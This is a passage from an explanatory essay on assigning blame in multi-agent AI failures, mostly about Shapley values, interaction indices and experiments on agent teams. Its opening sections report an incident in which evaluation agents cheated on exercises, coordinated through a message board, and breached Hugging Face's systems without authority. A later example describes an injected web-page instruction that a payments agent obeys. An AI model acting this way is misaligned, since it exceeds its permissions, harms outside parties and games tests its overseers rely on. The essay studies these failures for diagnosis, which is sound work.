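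Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for the research group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices with about 1,300 transcripts. This was far more text than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it, and they warn that those agents made errors. Their review did not cover OpenAI's safeguards. The main source on those is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's account of its own mistakes.

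Many parts failed in this case. OpenAI found that training had reinforced complex forms of cheating, which may have made the main model more likely to cheat in the tests. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. The shared server had security flaws. The monitors that OpenAI used on much of its other work were not running on these tests, and OpenAI estimated that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In late May, one internal team had seen an agent using a message board, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't know about the board or understand how much the agents were communicating.

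This is probably not a system accident by Perrow's standard. He excluded Chernobyl and Bhopal because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. The same seems true here, and an organization with the habits Dietterich describes would have gotten the May warning to the right people.

The agents also had no authority for what they did. Their instructions limited each of them to one intended way of solving its exercise, and nobody had permitted them to contact one another or touch another company's systems. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated because its task did not cover Hugging Face. Another agent then posted a "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization and continued, although neither agent could authorize the other. Some agents refused to take part, so refusal was possible, and an investigator could reasonably record a separate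 fault for each agent that joined.

Seven hundred separate faults would not fully explain the incident. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a long run. Some agents risked failing their own exercises to run experiments whose results could help only the others. Those experiments would have been pointless without a shared channel. The investigators add that coordination also caused conflicts, and that they can't tell how much of it helped and how much was a distraction.

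The spread of the attack also suggests that agents influenced one another. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined. But about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one model, and copies that read the same news may make the same choice without influencing one another. The agent that hesitated until it read "GO" is better evidence of influence, though it is only one case.

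Another cause was a mismatch between what the agents expected of the scoring program and what it did. Many agents had already obtained the answers to their exercises by cheating. They had also read the published description of ExploitGym, which led them to expect the program to check how they had found each answer. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the check worked. OpenAI's version of the program had no such check, so the answers they already had would have passed. This resembles the cents and dollars case, because one side acted on a specification the other did not use. It also supports Perrow's worry about safeguards, though in an unusual way, because the agents were responding to a safeguard that didn't exist. Correcting their mistake would hardly have been a good repair, because they would probably have submitted the stolen answers and stopped.

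The evidence for simpler repairs is stronger. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used around its public products. Neither report describes a rerun with only communication cut off, so nobody knows how large the attack would have been without the message board. The closest thing to such a test was an accident early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at once and activity fell sharply. The coordinators' contribution can't be determined from that drop because so many other agents stopped at the same time.

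Communication alone was not enough to cause the harm, either. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May, but the Hugging Face breach came only in July. Perrow complained that investigators blame whatever conditions they find after an accident and never examine the plants where the same conditions did no harm. An investigator of agents can avoid this mistake by comparing the failed runs with runs where agents found the board and no harm followed.

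For attribution, normal accident theory mainly provides a reason to consider connections as possible causes. Perrow's chart of the features of complex systems includes the common-mode connection, a part that serves several others. OpenAI's design had no links between the agents, but it gave them all the same software server. Someone using Perrow's chart might have asked, before July, what the agents could do to one another through that server.

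The theory has no procedure for identifying which interaction did the harm. Even the four failures at Three Mile Island form 11 combinations of two or more. Knowing that each failure was manageable alone doesn't tell an engineer which of the 11 combinations would have been enough to melt the core. The 1,200 agents on the message board form 719,400 pairs, not counting larger groups, and Perrow's chart puts all of them in the same cell.

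## What do Shapley scores for pairs of agents measure?

Perrow's chart can't show which of 719,400 pairs of agents an investigator should look at first. Cooperative game theory can, in principle, give every pair a score. This branch of mathematics studies players who achieve something as a group, usually to work out how to divide the result among them. In a diagnosis, investigators use it to divide up the harm, or the credit for preventing it.

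The calculation starts from a value function v(S), which gives the outcome for every set S of players. When the players are agents, an investigator first has to decide which outcome to measure and what happens to the agents outside S. The investigator could switch those agents off, replace them with simpler ones or repair their faults, and each choice produces a different v.

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to turn these outcomes into one score per player. Put the players in some order, add them one at a time, and record how much the outcome changes when player i joins. The Shapley value of i is the average of that change over all possible orders. For n players:

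φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves i out, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the players in S come before i.

Tarkowski, Michalak and colleagues (2018), in *Game-theoretic Network Centrality*, list four axioms that this rule alone satisfies, taking the value of the empty set as 0:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the value of the full set.
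- Symmetry: two players with the same effect on every set get the same score.
- Null player: a player that never changes the outcome gets zero.
- Additivity: if one outcome is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of their scores.

Anyone who accepts all four has to accept the Shapley value, which is much of its appeal.

### Three games with the same scores

Let v(S) be the harm that would remain if we repaired the faults of every agent outside S. For the wrong account number and the skipped check, each fault alone has value 0 and both together have value 1. For the file sent twice, either fault alone has value 1, and so do both together. If two agents each waste half of a budget and v is the share wasted, each fault alone has value 1/2 and both together have value 1.

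| Game | v(A) | v(B) | v(AB) | Shapley value of each agent | v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive (wasted budget) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Joint (wrong number, skipped check) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | +1 |
| Overdetermined (file sent twice) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |

In the joint game, the agent that joins first adds nothing and the other adds 1, so each averages a half over the two orders. In the overdetermined game, the first to join adds 1 and the other adds nothing, which gives the same average. But the engineer needs different advice in each case, because repairing one agent halves the wasted budget, prevents the wrong payment (the joint game), and does nothing about the leak (the overdetermined game).

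No per-agent formula that keeps the efficiency and symmetry axioms can distinguish the three games. Efficiency makes the two scores add up to 1 and symmetry makes them equal, so each agent gets a half in every game.

The last column does distinguish the games, because it compares the joint effect of the two faults with the sum of their separate effects. *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) explains, for the related problem of combining several criteria, that a positive interaction behaves roughly like "and" and a negative one like "or". The interaction is positive for the wrong payment, which needed both a wrong number and a skipped check, and negative for the leak, which needed only one of the two emails.

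### The index for a pair in a larger group

With more than two agents, the joint effect of a pair can depend on who else is present. Tarkowski and colleagues credit Owen with the solution, in 1972, of averaging the effect over the possible groups of other players. Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players in cooperative games*, put the idea on an axiomatic footing and covered groups of any size. For a pair i and j, the Shapley interaction index is:

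I(i, j) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ]

Here S runs over every set that leaves out both i and j. The weights again come from random orders. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) describes fusing i and j into one artificial player, shuffling it among the others, and measuring the pair's joint effect on top of the players that came before it. The index also equals the Shapley value of i when j is always present, minus the Shapley value of i when j is absent. So it measures how much one agent's score depends on the other agent being present.

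The Harsanyi dividend gives a set of players whatever value its smaller subsets don't already account for. The dividend of a single agent is its own value, v({i}). The dividend of a pair is v({i, j}) minus the two single dividends, and larger sets follow the same pattern:

d(S) = v(S) − the sum of d(T) over all non-empty sets T strictly inside S

With only two agents, the pair's dividend equals its interaction index. The dividends together lose no information, because any set's value is the sum of the dividends of its subsets. The Shapley value can be computed by splitting each set's dividend equally among its members. In the joint game, the only nonzero dividend is the pair's +1. The Shapley value assigns half of it to each agent, which loses the information that it belonged to the pair.

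### The refund in numbers

The faults in the cents and dollars case aren't faults by either agent's specification, so it is easier to count repairs. Let v(S) = 1 if the next $50 refund comes out right after the agents in S switch conventions, and 0 otherwise. Counting repairs instead of faults reverses the signs in the last table, so a joint failure now has an index of −1 and an overdetermined one +1. (The Shapley values stay at a half.)

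Switching either agent alone corrects the refund, but switching both produces the opposite error, so v(∅) = 0, v(A) = v(B) = 1 and v(AB) = 0. Each agent adds 1 if it switches first and subtracts 1 if it switches second. Both Shapley values are therefore 0, the same as for an agent that has no effect. The interaction index is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2.

For two agents and a pass-or-fail outcome, the lowest possible index is −2, which occurs only when either change works alone but the two together fail. An investigator who saw only per-agent scores of zero would stop there, whereas an index of −2 shows that the problem lies in the pair. The index doesn't show that units are involved, so someone still has to read the two specifications.

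We can add the stated unit as a third player, U. When U is in the set, the refund is right whatever the two conventions are. A, B and U can arrive in six orders. U adds 1 when it comes first, because nothing has fixed the refund yet, and 1 when it comes last, because the two switches have cancelled out. It adds nothing when it comes second. U therefore adds 1 in four of the six orders, for a score of 2/3. Each agent adds 1 in the two orders where it comes first and subtracts 1 in the one order where only the other agent comes before it, for a score of 1/6.

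The link between the agents now gets most of the credit for the repair. It got none before because it wasn't one of the players, and a Shapley calculation can only score players. Anything that stays the same in every run, such as an unlabelled number field, can't receive blame however much it contributed. An investigator who lists only agents as players has therefore ruled out the link before running anything.

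The scores also depend on how the link is entered in the list of players. Stating the unit takes two habits, since the intake agent has to write it and the payments agent has to use it. If each habit is a separate player, and neither helps without the other, each habit scores 1/3 and each of the two switches still scores 1/6. If we then credit each habit to the agent that performs it, each agent gets 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. The link again has no score of its own, although the system and the possible repairs are the same.

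### Which index?

The Shapley interaction index breaks the efficiency axiom, because the individual scores already add up to the whole outcome and the pair scores are added to them. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that if an outcome needs all n agents, each pair scores 1/(n − 1), so the pair scores add up to n/2. For a failure that needs ten agents, the pair scores total 5 for a harm of 1.

Their alternative, the Shapley-Taylor index, restores efficiency. When it covers single players and pairs, each player's score is only what it achieves alone, and everything else goes to the pairs. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) object in *Faith-Shap* that the single scores then leave out the effect an agent has when it works with others. Their own index also satisfies efficiency, but its single and pair scores are chosen so that their sums best reproduce v across all sets. The scores are fitted by weighted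 least-squares regression, which must be exact for the empty set and the full set.

All three indices are linear in v, treat interchangeable players alike and give zero to any pair that includes a player with no effect. They still give different scores for the refund game with the stated unit. The figures below follow from the published formulas. The first column shows the scores for single players, which are ordinary Shapley values.

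| | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake agent | 1/6 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Payments agent | 1/6 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Stated unit | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Intake and payments | −1 | −4/3 | −1 |
| Intake and unit | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Payments and unit | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every column gives the pair of agents the most negative score, but only the Shapley values show that the stated unit is the best repair. Under the other two indices, its single score matches the agents', so a reader could identify it only by noticing that its pair scores are less negative than theirs.

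The sign of a pair's score can also depend on the index. Tsai and colleagues imagine a task that needs at least two of 11 people, where each person contributes 1 unit and each pair loses 0.1 through friction. A sensible pair score would be about −0.1. Faith-Shap gives −0.091, the Shapley interaction index gives 0, and Shapley-Taylor gives +0.1. The last two put more weight on the point at which a second person makes the task possible, which hides the friction. A report that two agents "interact positively" therefore means little unless it names the index.

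### Scores built on a network

So far, any set of players could act together. In 1977 Roger Myerson restricted this with a graph of links between players, assuming that only players who can communicate can cooperate. If the links within a set don't connect all its members, directly or through other members, the set splits into connected pieces and its value is the sum of their values. The Myerson value is the ordinary Shapley value of this restricted game, so it scores players rather than links, although the links affect the scores.

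The position value treats the links between agents as the players, computes a Shapley value for each link, and splits that value equally between the two agents the link connects. Shan and Zhang (2016), in *Characterizations of the position value for hypergraph communication situations*, credit it to Meessen (1988), and Borm, Owen and Tijs characterized it for tree-shaped networks in 1992.

Suppose a research agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction, a planning agent passes the instruction on, and a payments agent obeys it. The harm requires both the research agent and the payments agent, which can communicate only through the planning agent.

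| Rule | Research agent | Planning agent | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, ignoring the network | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Myerson value | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Position value | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The harm needs both links, so the position value gives each link 1/2. Each link's score is split equally between its two agents, so the planner, which is on both links, gets 1/4 from each. This rule generally gives go-betweens high scores. In a six-player example from Shan and Zhang, the three players who create the value get 1/8 each and the three who connect them get 5/24 each. It is debatable whether a go-between deserves the largest share of blame, but the link scores are useful even before they are split, because they show that cutting either link would have prevented the payment.

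Shan and Zhang define the position value only for games in which single players are worth 0, but in the refund example each agent alone is worth 1. Subtracting those solo values leaves −2, all of which belongs to the one link. The position value splits this score equally, giving each agent −1. Adding the solo values back gives each agent 0, the same uninformative result as before. The link's score of −2 was the right finding, but splitting it between the agents lost it.

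Yamada, Matsubae and Akamatsu's more recent *An Edge-Based Shapley Value for Supply Chain Network Analysis* (2025) defines the value function on sets of supply routes, so a route can matter for what flows along it, but its last step is again to compute scores for the suppliers. This suits their purpose, because finding which firm's failure would hurt most requires a score for each firm. In their simulations, losing the three top-scoring suppliers destroyed 93.4% of the supply value on average, against 88.1% for the three with the most connections. When the failure is a misread unit, however, a score for the link is more useful.

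### Cost, larger groups and order

An exact calculation needs the outcome for every set of players, and n players form 2ⁿ sets. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) ran all 32 combinations of five components of a single agent and noted that each further component would double the work. Ten agents form 1,024 sets and twenty form over a million, and each set needs several runs.

Sampling random orders avoids many of these runs. Dhamdhere and colleagues use a different shortcut to explain models that read text. They first find the words with high individual scores, then look for interactions only among those words. That is reasonable for a film review but would be a bad way to screen agents. Both agents in the refund case have individual scores of zero, so the screen would discard the pair with the strongest interaction.

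Pair scores can also miss what happens among three agents. Suppose a harmful payment goes through when at least two of three reviewers approve it. If the third reviewer hasn't approved, the other two add 1 together and nothing alone, so their joint effect is +1. If the third has approved, either of the others is enough, and their joint effect is −1. The Shapley interaction index averages the two effects, so every pair scores exactly zero, even though no reviewer can get the payment through alone. Dhamdhere and colleagues use this majority game to criticize the index. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3, while Faith-Shap's formula also gives zero. The same cancellation occurs on a smaller scale in the refund table, where the intake agent and the stated unit score zero together because their joint effect is −1 when the payments agent hasn't switched and +1 when it has.

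The index has no direction either, since I(A, B) = I(B, A). This is partly a strength in the refund case, because the finding no longer depends on which agent acted first. But the index can't show whether the intake agent's message changed what the payments agent did or the reverse. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) adds that the same set of agents can have different effects under different orders or routing rules, so an unordered set doesn't fully specify a run.

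Tarkowski and colleagues describe games that assign a value to every ordered group instead. Ten agents form 9,864,101 ordered groups, counting the empty one. The analyst still has to decide who gets each group's dividend, which is another form of the tie-break between the earliest and latest step. One published rule splits the dividend equally, and another gives all of it to the agent that came last.

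Jiang and colleagues avoid the reruns by asking a language model to work out from a single trace which pieces of content supported the final output. They then compute agents' shares from that. They describe the support for each piece of output with "and" and "or" only, so adding an agent can never undo what a smaller set achieved. This can't represent the refund game, where the second switch breaks what the first one fixed. The trace of one overpayment also doesn't record what would have happened if both teams had switched.

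### One failure, four answers

The sign of an interaction depends on choices the analyst makes before applying the formula. In the table below, A is the intake agent, B is the payments agent, and every row describes the same overpaid refund.

| What v(S) measures | v(A) | v(B) | v(AB) | Each agent's Shapley value | Interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the shop overpays with only the agents in S running | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | +1 |
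| 1 if the refund is right after the agents in S switch | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Dollars of error that the switches remove | 4,950 | 4,950 | 4,900.50 | 2,450.25 | −4,999.50 |
| Powers of ten by which the switches reduce the payment | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The top row uses a different baseline from the others because it removes agents instead of changing them. Removal shows only that nothing gets paid here unless both agents run, so the refund looks just like the joint failure.

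The other rows share a baseline and differ in scale. In dollars, underpaying by $49.50 is a small error compared with overpaying by $4,950, so switching both agents looks nearly as good as switching one. The index is about −1 times the value of a single repair, the same as for a joint failure when v counts repairs, and the reversal that identifies a mismatch has almost disappeared. Each switch divides the payment by 100 whatever the other agent does, so the interaction is exactly zero on the last row's scale.

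All of these rows are correct, including the last, since the two conventions do combine by multiplying. The conflict appears only when v measures whether the customer got the right amount, which is what the shop cares about. An investigator should therefore choose v for the harm that matters and then check whether the sign changes on another reasonable scale, as it often does. If a job takes 10 minutes with neither of two faults, 20 with either and 35 with both, the interaction is +5 minutes. Measured in ratios, it is negative, because each fault alone doubles the time but both together multiply it by 3.5 rather than 4.

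### Do shares mean anything when causes interact?

A half share for each agent seems to measure how much that agent did. In *Apportioning causal responsibility*, an essay from 1988, the philosopher Elliott Sober (2010) considers when such shares make sense. He begins with a particle that gravity and electricity both accelerate. One law gives the gravitational force from the masses, and another gives the electrical force from the charges. Each force therefore has its own size, and the two add, so it is reasonable to ask which contributed more.

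When causes interact, they don't contribute separate amounts that can be compared. The wrong account number and the skipped check each did harm only because of the other. Both are causes, which is consistent with Sober's argument, but the facts of the case don't determine how much of the lost money was due to the wrong number. The score of 0.5 comes from the symmetry axiom. In the wasted-budget game, the same score measures a real quantity, the half of the budget that one agent wasted.

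A defender of Shapley division can reply that it is meant to divide credit fairly, not to measure physical contributions. Tarkowski and colleagues say it is only "fair" to split a dividend equally, because the members achieved it jointly. That is a claim about how to treat people, which Sober's argument does not challenge. Courts and insurers have to divide losses whether or not each cause contributed a definite fraction. Strassfeld, in *Causal Comparisons*, asks whether comparing causes is a feasible way to apportion legal responsibility, and starts from the several things people mean by calling one cause more important than another. *Brute Luck and Responsibility* (2010) goes further and bases partial responsibility on partial causal contribution, the notion that Sober's argument puts in doubt.

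The Shapley value of a fault is the average harm it would add if the faults arrived in random order. An engineer with one failed run rarely needs to know this average, because the faults in that run arrived in a particular order and the repair has to work in the existing system.

If the two teams in the refund case have to share the $4,950 loss, splitting it equally is a fair convention, and the symmetry of the case supports it. But the equal split is useless as an explanation of what went wrong, because it suggests that each agent was half at fault.

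The best reply may be to report the dividends without splitting them among the agents. For the refund, these are +1 for switching the intake agent, +1 for switching the payments agent and −2 for switching both. Sober's objection doesn't apply because no agent is assigned a share, and the −2 stays attached to the pair. This requires reporting three numbers instead of two for two agents, and 1,023 instead of ten for ten agents.

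## What have experiments on coalitions of agents found?

Experiments have mostly used small teams because the number of combinations grows quickly with team size. In *Agents That Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested every combination of agents in teams of four to six. They repeated the tests with several ways of changing an agent, which shows how much the results depend on the type of change.

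### Four ways to change an agent

The teams worked on four benchmarks. PlanCraft involves crafting items under Minecraft's rules, WorkBench involves office tasks with calendars, email and customer records, BrowseComp-Plus consists of research questions about a fixed collection of documents, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems. In the main experiments, every agent ran on GPT-5.4.

Each team also worked in four layouts. Agents could work independently, share findings with all their peers, report to an orchestrator that assigned the work, or both share findings and report to the orchestrator. Lu and colleagues then removed agents, had a judge model predict the effect of removing them, switched them to another model (GPT-OSS-120B), or gave them prompts that an automatic optimizer had improved. An agent's score is the average change in task success that the intervention causes.

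Removing an agent usually lowered success. In teams with an orchestrator, removing the orchestrator did the most damage, with Shapley values between −0.16 and −0.34, but switching it to the other model changed success by only −0.04 to +0.03. These teams needed an orchestrator, and it hardly mattered which of the two models filled the role. On LiveCodeBench, removing the Coder had a Shapley value of about −0.6 in the two layouts without an orchestrator, because only the Coder could edit the program and a team without it could not solve anything. Giving the Coder a better prompt added just 0.02 to 0.03.

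The refund case would also have a different outcome under each intervention. The last column below is worked out from this invented case, and success means the customer gets $50.

| Change to one agent | Where the effect was large | Would the refund come out right? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it | orchestrators, the Coder | no, nothing is paid |
| Imagine removing it | mostly orchestrators | no, if the judge imagines correctly |
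| Replace its model | the Coder, sometimes the agent that validates crafting plans | no, the new model follows the same specification |
| Improve its prompt | some office specialists, such as the calendar agent | yes, if the new prompt changes the unit |

An investigator who tried only the first three would find that neither agent makes any difference to the refund.

Lu and colleagues show that the choice of intervention matters in practice too. They used different scores to choose which agent in each team would get a better prompt. Choosing by removal scores gave an average success rate of 44.2%, while choosing by the measured effect of the new prompts gave 48.0% or 49.1%, depending on the formula. So the test should use the same kind of change that the engineer might make.

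### Can a judge imagine the missing agent?

A full set of Shapley values for all the PlanCraft teams cost about $27 using imagined removal, with a judge predicting the outcomes, and $705 using real runs. But the judges disagreed with the real runs on 30% to 52% of individual PlanCraft cases, mostly by predicting success where the team failed. GPT-5.4, the stronger judge, overestimated success more than the smaller GPT-5-mini did. Voting and self-criticism didn't consistently improve the predictions.

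The judges were better at ranking combinations of agents than at predicting how well each combination would do. They were also accurate in one easy setting, where programmers worked independently. There, they recognized that a team without the Coder could hardly produce a solution, which is clear from the job descriptions.

AgentLocate's judge has a related problem, because it must infer from a trace what would have happened if a step had been corrected. Lu and colleagues didn't test that kind of inference, so their result is a reason to check the judge's conclusions against reruns, but it doesn't show that those conclusions are wrong.

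### Changing one agent at a time

Leave-one-out is the simplest coalition experiment. The investigator changes one agent at a time and compares each result with the original team's. For a team of n agents, this takes n + 1 versions of the team, while the Shapley value takes about 2ⁿ. In these experiments, leave-one-out used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens than the Shapley value.

Leave-one-out rankings were fairly close to the Shapley rankings, with average correlations of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Lu and colleagues then changed the top-ranked agent, the top two, and so on, and averaged the success rates. Leave-one-out did only 0.004 worse than Shapley, against a typical value of 0.38. This comparison somewhat understates the difference between the methods, because the average includes the untouched team and the team with every agent changed, which have the same success rates whatever the ranking.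 Still, the result is good evidence that leave-one-out, which takes less computation, is usually enough for finding one bottleneck agent.

Leave-one-out did less well on WorkBench, where two agents had the same job. Removing either one barely hurt the team because the other could take over, so both scored near zero. The Shapley value also takes into account smaller teams with only one of the two agents, and each was useful in those teams. The correlation between the leave-one-out and Shapley rankings fell to between 0.10 and 0.50 in the layouts without an orchestrator.

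Leave-one-out assigns no blame to either sender of the confidential file, for the same reason. But it distinguishes that leak from the wasted budget and the skipped check, which the Shapley value can't do. It also shows that switching either agent would correct the refund, where both Shapley values are zero. The investigator still has to change both agents together to tell the refund from the skipped check. Testing every agent and every pair in a ten-agent team takes 56 versions of the team, compared with 1,024 for every combination, and would be enough to tell all four failures apart.

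Lu and colleagues already had the data to calculate interaction indices, since they ran every combination, but they report scores only for agents.

### When two agents do worse than one

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured how much worse agents perform when they have to work in pairs. They took 32 kinds of puzzle, such as mazes, family trees and meeting schedules, and divided the information so that neither half was enough to solve the puzzle. They then compared one agent that had the whole puzzle with two copies of the same model that had half each and exchanged messages. Across 11 models, pairs lost an average of 28% of the single agent's score.

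Some of that loss might come from the difficulty of combining two partial descriptions, which would be hard for one agent too. Sun and colleagues therefore gave both partial descriptions to a single agent:

| Puzzles | One agent, whole puzzle | One agent, both partial views | Two agents, one view each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 |
| Relational | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 |
| Constraints | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 |

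Between 80% and 86% of the loss appears only in the last column. The model and the information are the same in the last two columns, so this is the strongest evidence in these studies that dividing work between agents can itself cause failures.

The puzzles also let agents choose conventions, such as which corner to number a grid from and whether to give the row or the column first. The grader accepts any of these on the path puzzles, so the choice does no harm unless the agents lose track of it. In one run, an agent looking at a street map listed its walls with rows and columns swapped. Its partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls, and the agreed route relied on them. This resembles the refund example, except that the first agent had misreported its own map, so a per-agent diagnosis would also be reasonable.

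Agents recovered about 38% of the loss (±14 percentage points) when instructed to cite the source of each claim, ask their partner a specific question, write down the combined information and recheck the answer. Sun and colleagues used artificial puzzles, and stronger models lost less than weaker ones, so the percentages may not apply to newer models doing ordinary work.

### A worked pair

The same study paired Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a much weaker model, GPT-4.1 nano. The published values are 0.869 for Sonnet, 0.352 for nano and 0.731 for the pair. With v(∅) = 0, the interaction index is

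0.731 − 0.869 − 0.352 = −0.490.

Much of this apparently severe conflict comes from overlapping abilities. Sonnet can solve most of the puzzles nano can, so adding their separate scores counts those puzzles twice. The scores sum to 1.221, and no pair can score above 1, so even a perfect pair would have an index of −0.221.

The pair also scored lower than Sonnet, its stronger member, which is more informative. If overlap were the only problem, the pair could match Sonnet's score by submitting Sonnet's answer every time. The lower score means that something was lost when the two worked together.

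The size of the loss depends on what 0.869 measures, which the paper describes in two ways. An appendix defines it as Sonnet's score when working alone with the whole puzzle, while the main text describes it as the score of two Sonnets working as a pair. The main text is more likely to be right, because another table lists Sonnet's score alone as 0.945. If so, the mixed pair scored 0.214 below Sonnet alone.

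The second reading also allows a fairer calculation, in which every run has two agents with half the puzzle each and the only change is which model fills each place:

| First agent | Second agent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| nano | nano | 0.352 |
| Sonnet | nano | 0.731 |
| nano | Sonnet | 0.732 |
| Sonnet | Sonnet | 0.869 |

Upgrading one agent adds about 0.38, and upgrading the other as well adds only about 0.14 more. The interaction between the two upgrades is 0.869 − 0.731 − 0.732 + 0.352 = −0.242, about half the size of the first figure. Its meaning is also milder, since it shows that one strong agent makes up for much of a weak partner's shortfall.

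### How much do interactions explain?

Liu's 32-combination experiment is evidence against assuming that interactions matter more than individual agents. It tested combinations of five parts of one agent's prompt (planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection), so it applies to teams of agents only by analogy.

Liu fitted two formulas to 32 scores that a small Llama model achieved, with different combinations of parts, on questions requiring several facts. The first formula gave each part a fixed effect, ignoring interactions, and explained 91.6% of the variance. The second added a term for every pair of parts and explained 93.7%. But when predicting combinations left out of the fitting, the simple formula explained 87.2% and the pairwise one only 74.8%. The pairwise formula was partly fitting noise, because it had 16 numbers to estimate from 32 scores.

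Much of the simple formula's success comes from one part, tool use. The average score was 0.204 with tool use and 0.043 without it, and Liu's published scores imply that this difference alone accounts for about 86% of the variance. The tool-use instructions also told the agent how to submit an answer, so an agent without them was at a disadvantage whatever other parts it had. When one part matters this much, a formula without interactions will seem accurate even if the other parts strongly affect one another.

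There was some sign that the parts interacted. Adding structured reasoning to tool use lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.217, and adding reflection instead lowered it to 0.212, but adding both gave 0.271. Liu calculates a dividend of +0.175 for the three parts together, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.352. On a mathematics benchmark, the same dividend was close to zero.

Liu also reran some combinations with ten random seeds. The joint effect of reasoning and reflection on an agent with tools was +0.126 in the first run (0.271 − 0.217 − 0.212 + 0.284) and +0.045 using the ten-seed averages. The three-way effect may be real, but it is probably smaller than the first estimate.

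### Interaction without contact

Agents can have an interaction index well away from zero without communicating. *Det-MASO* (Wu and Yang, 2026) trains several small neural networks to score stocks from the same market data. These agents are not language models and don't exchange messages. A scheduler combines their scores into one forecast.

After training, Wu and Yang calculate the exact Shapley interaction index for every pair of agents. The method has at most five agents, so there are at most 32 sets to evaluate. They value each set by how closely its combined forecast matches the ranking of later returns, and use the indices to describe which agents complement each other. The indices are not used in training, which keeps the networks different by penalizing correlated outputs.

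A positive index here means that two forecasts are more useful together, and a negative one usually means that they contain much of the same information. Neither is evidence that one agent influenced the other. The same is true in Lu and colleagues' independent layout, where the system returns the first successful attempt. If two agents can each solve a task alone, v(A) = v(B) = v(AB) = 1 and the index is −1, even though they never interacted. Before attributing a failure to a link, an investigator therefore has to show that the link exists and that changing it changes the outcome.

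### Very large populations

Simulated markets and social networks can contain thousands of agents, and the event to explain may be a single crash. One way to apply the Shapley value is to treat each agent's action at each time step as a player. For any set S of these actions, v(S) is the severity of the crash when the actions in S stay as they happened and a neutral action, such as "do nothing", replaces the others. Adding up an agent's Shapley values over time gives its total contribution to the crash, and adding up all agents' values at each step shows which step mattered most.

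A thousand agents over 50 steps make 50,000 players, so the analyst has to estimate the scores from random orders. With a million agents, even one random order would take a million reruns. The Aumann–Shapley value avoids this by changing all the agents gradually and together. Let x(i) run from 0, where agent i behaves neutrally, to 1, where it does what it actually did, and let f be the resulting harm. The score is

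φ(i) = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x(i) dt, with every x equal to t.

The derivative measures how sensitive the harm is to agent i at each stage, and the integral averages this over the whole change. If the simulation is differentiable, software can compute the derivatives for all the agents in one backward pass, so even with a million agents, the simulation doesn't have to be rerun for each one.

Both methods score individual agents or actions, but not pairs, so they miss the interaction in the refund example. Suppose the intake team has switched conventions with probability x and the payments team, independently, with probability y. The refund is right when exactly one of them has switched. If f now stands for the probability of a correct refund, then f = x + y − 2xy. Along the path x = y = t, the derivative with respect to x is 1 − 2t, which falls from +1 to −1 as t goes from 0 to 1 and averages zero. The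 interaction appears only in the second derivative, ∂²f/∂x∂y = −2. An analyst could calculate second derivatives for a few suspicious pairs, but a million agents have almost 500 billion pairs.

### From average success to one harmful run

Apart from the simulated crash, these experiments measure how well a team does its task. A wrong answer to a puzzle and a $5,000 refund both count as failures, although only the refund costs somebody money. In Lu and colleagues' work, the closest thing to a measure of harm is a test of a simulated medical team on questions about diagnosis and medical ethics.

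Switching the team's specialist doctor agent to another model raised the ethics score by 0.06 and slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy. Switching the safety reviewer's model lowered the ethics score by 0.08. So an agent can help with one objective and hurt another, and measuring accuracy alone would not show this. Replacing the models of three agents raised the ethics score by four percentage points without reducing accuracy, but that gain amounts to about eight of the test's 200 ethics questions.

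Averages are more useful for deciding how to improve a system than for explaining a particular failure. A change that helps on most tasks is worth making even if it would not have prevented that failure. But if two agents help each other on half the tasks and interfere with each other on the other half, their interaction could average zero even though they interfered on the task that failed.

Averaging can also hide a rare failure. Suppose the shop tests its agents on 100 customer requests, two of which are refunds. The interaction index for switching conventions is −2 on each refund and zero on the other 98 requests, so the average is −0.04. An engineer would probably dismiss a score that small as ordinary variation between runs.

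## Can credit assignment from reinforcement learning be used to assign blame?

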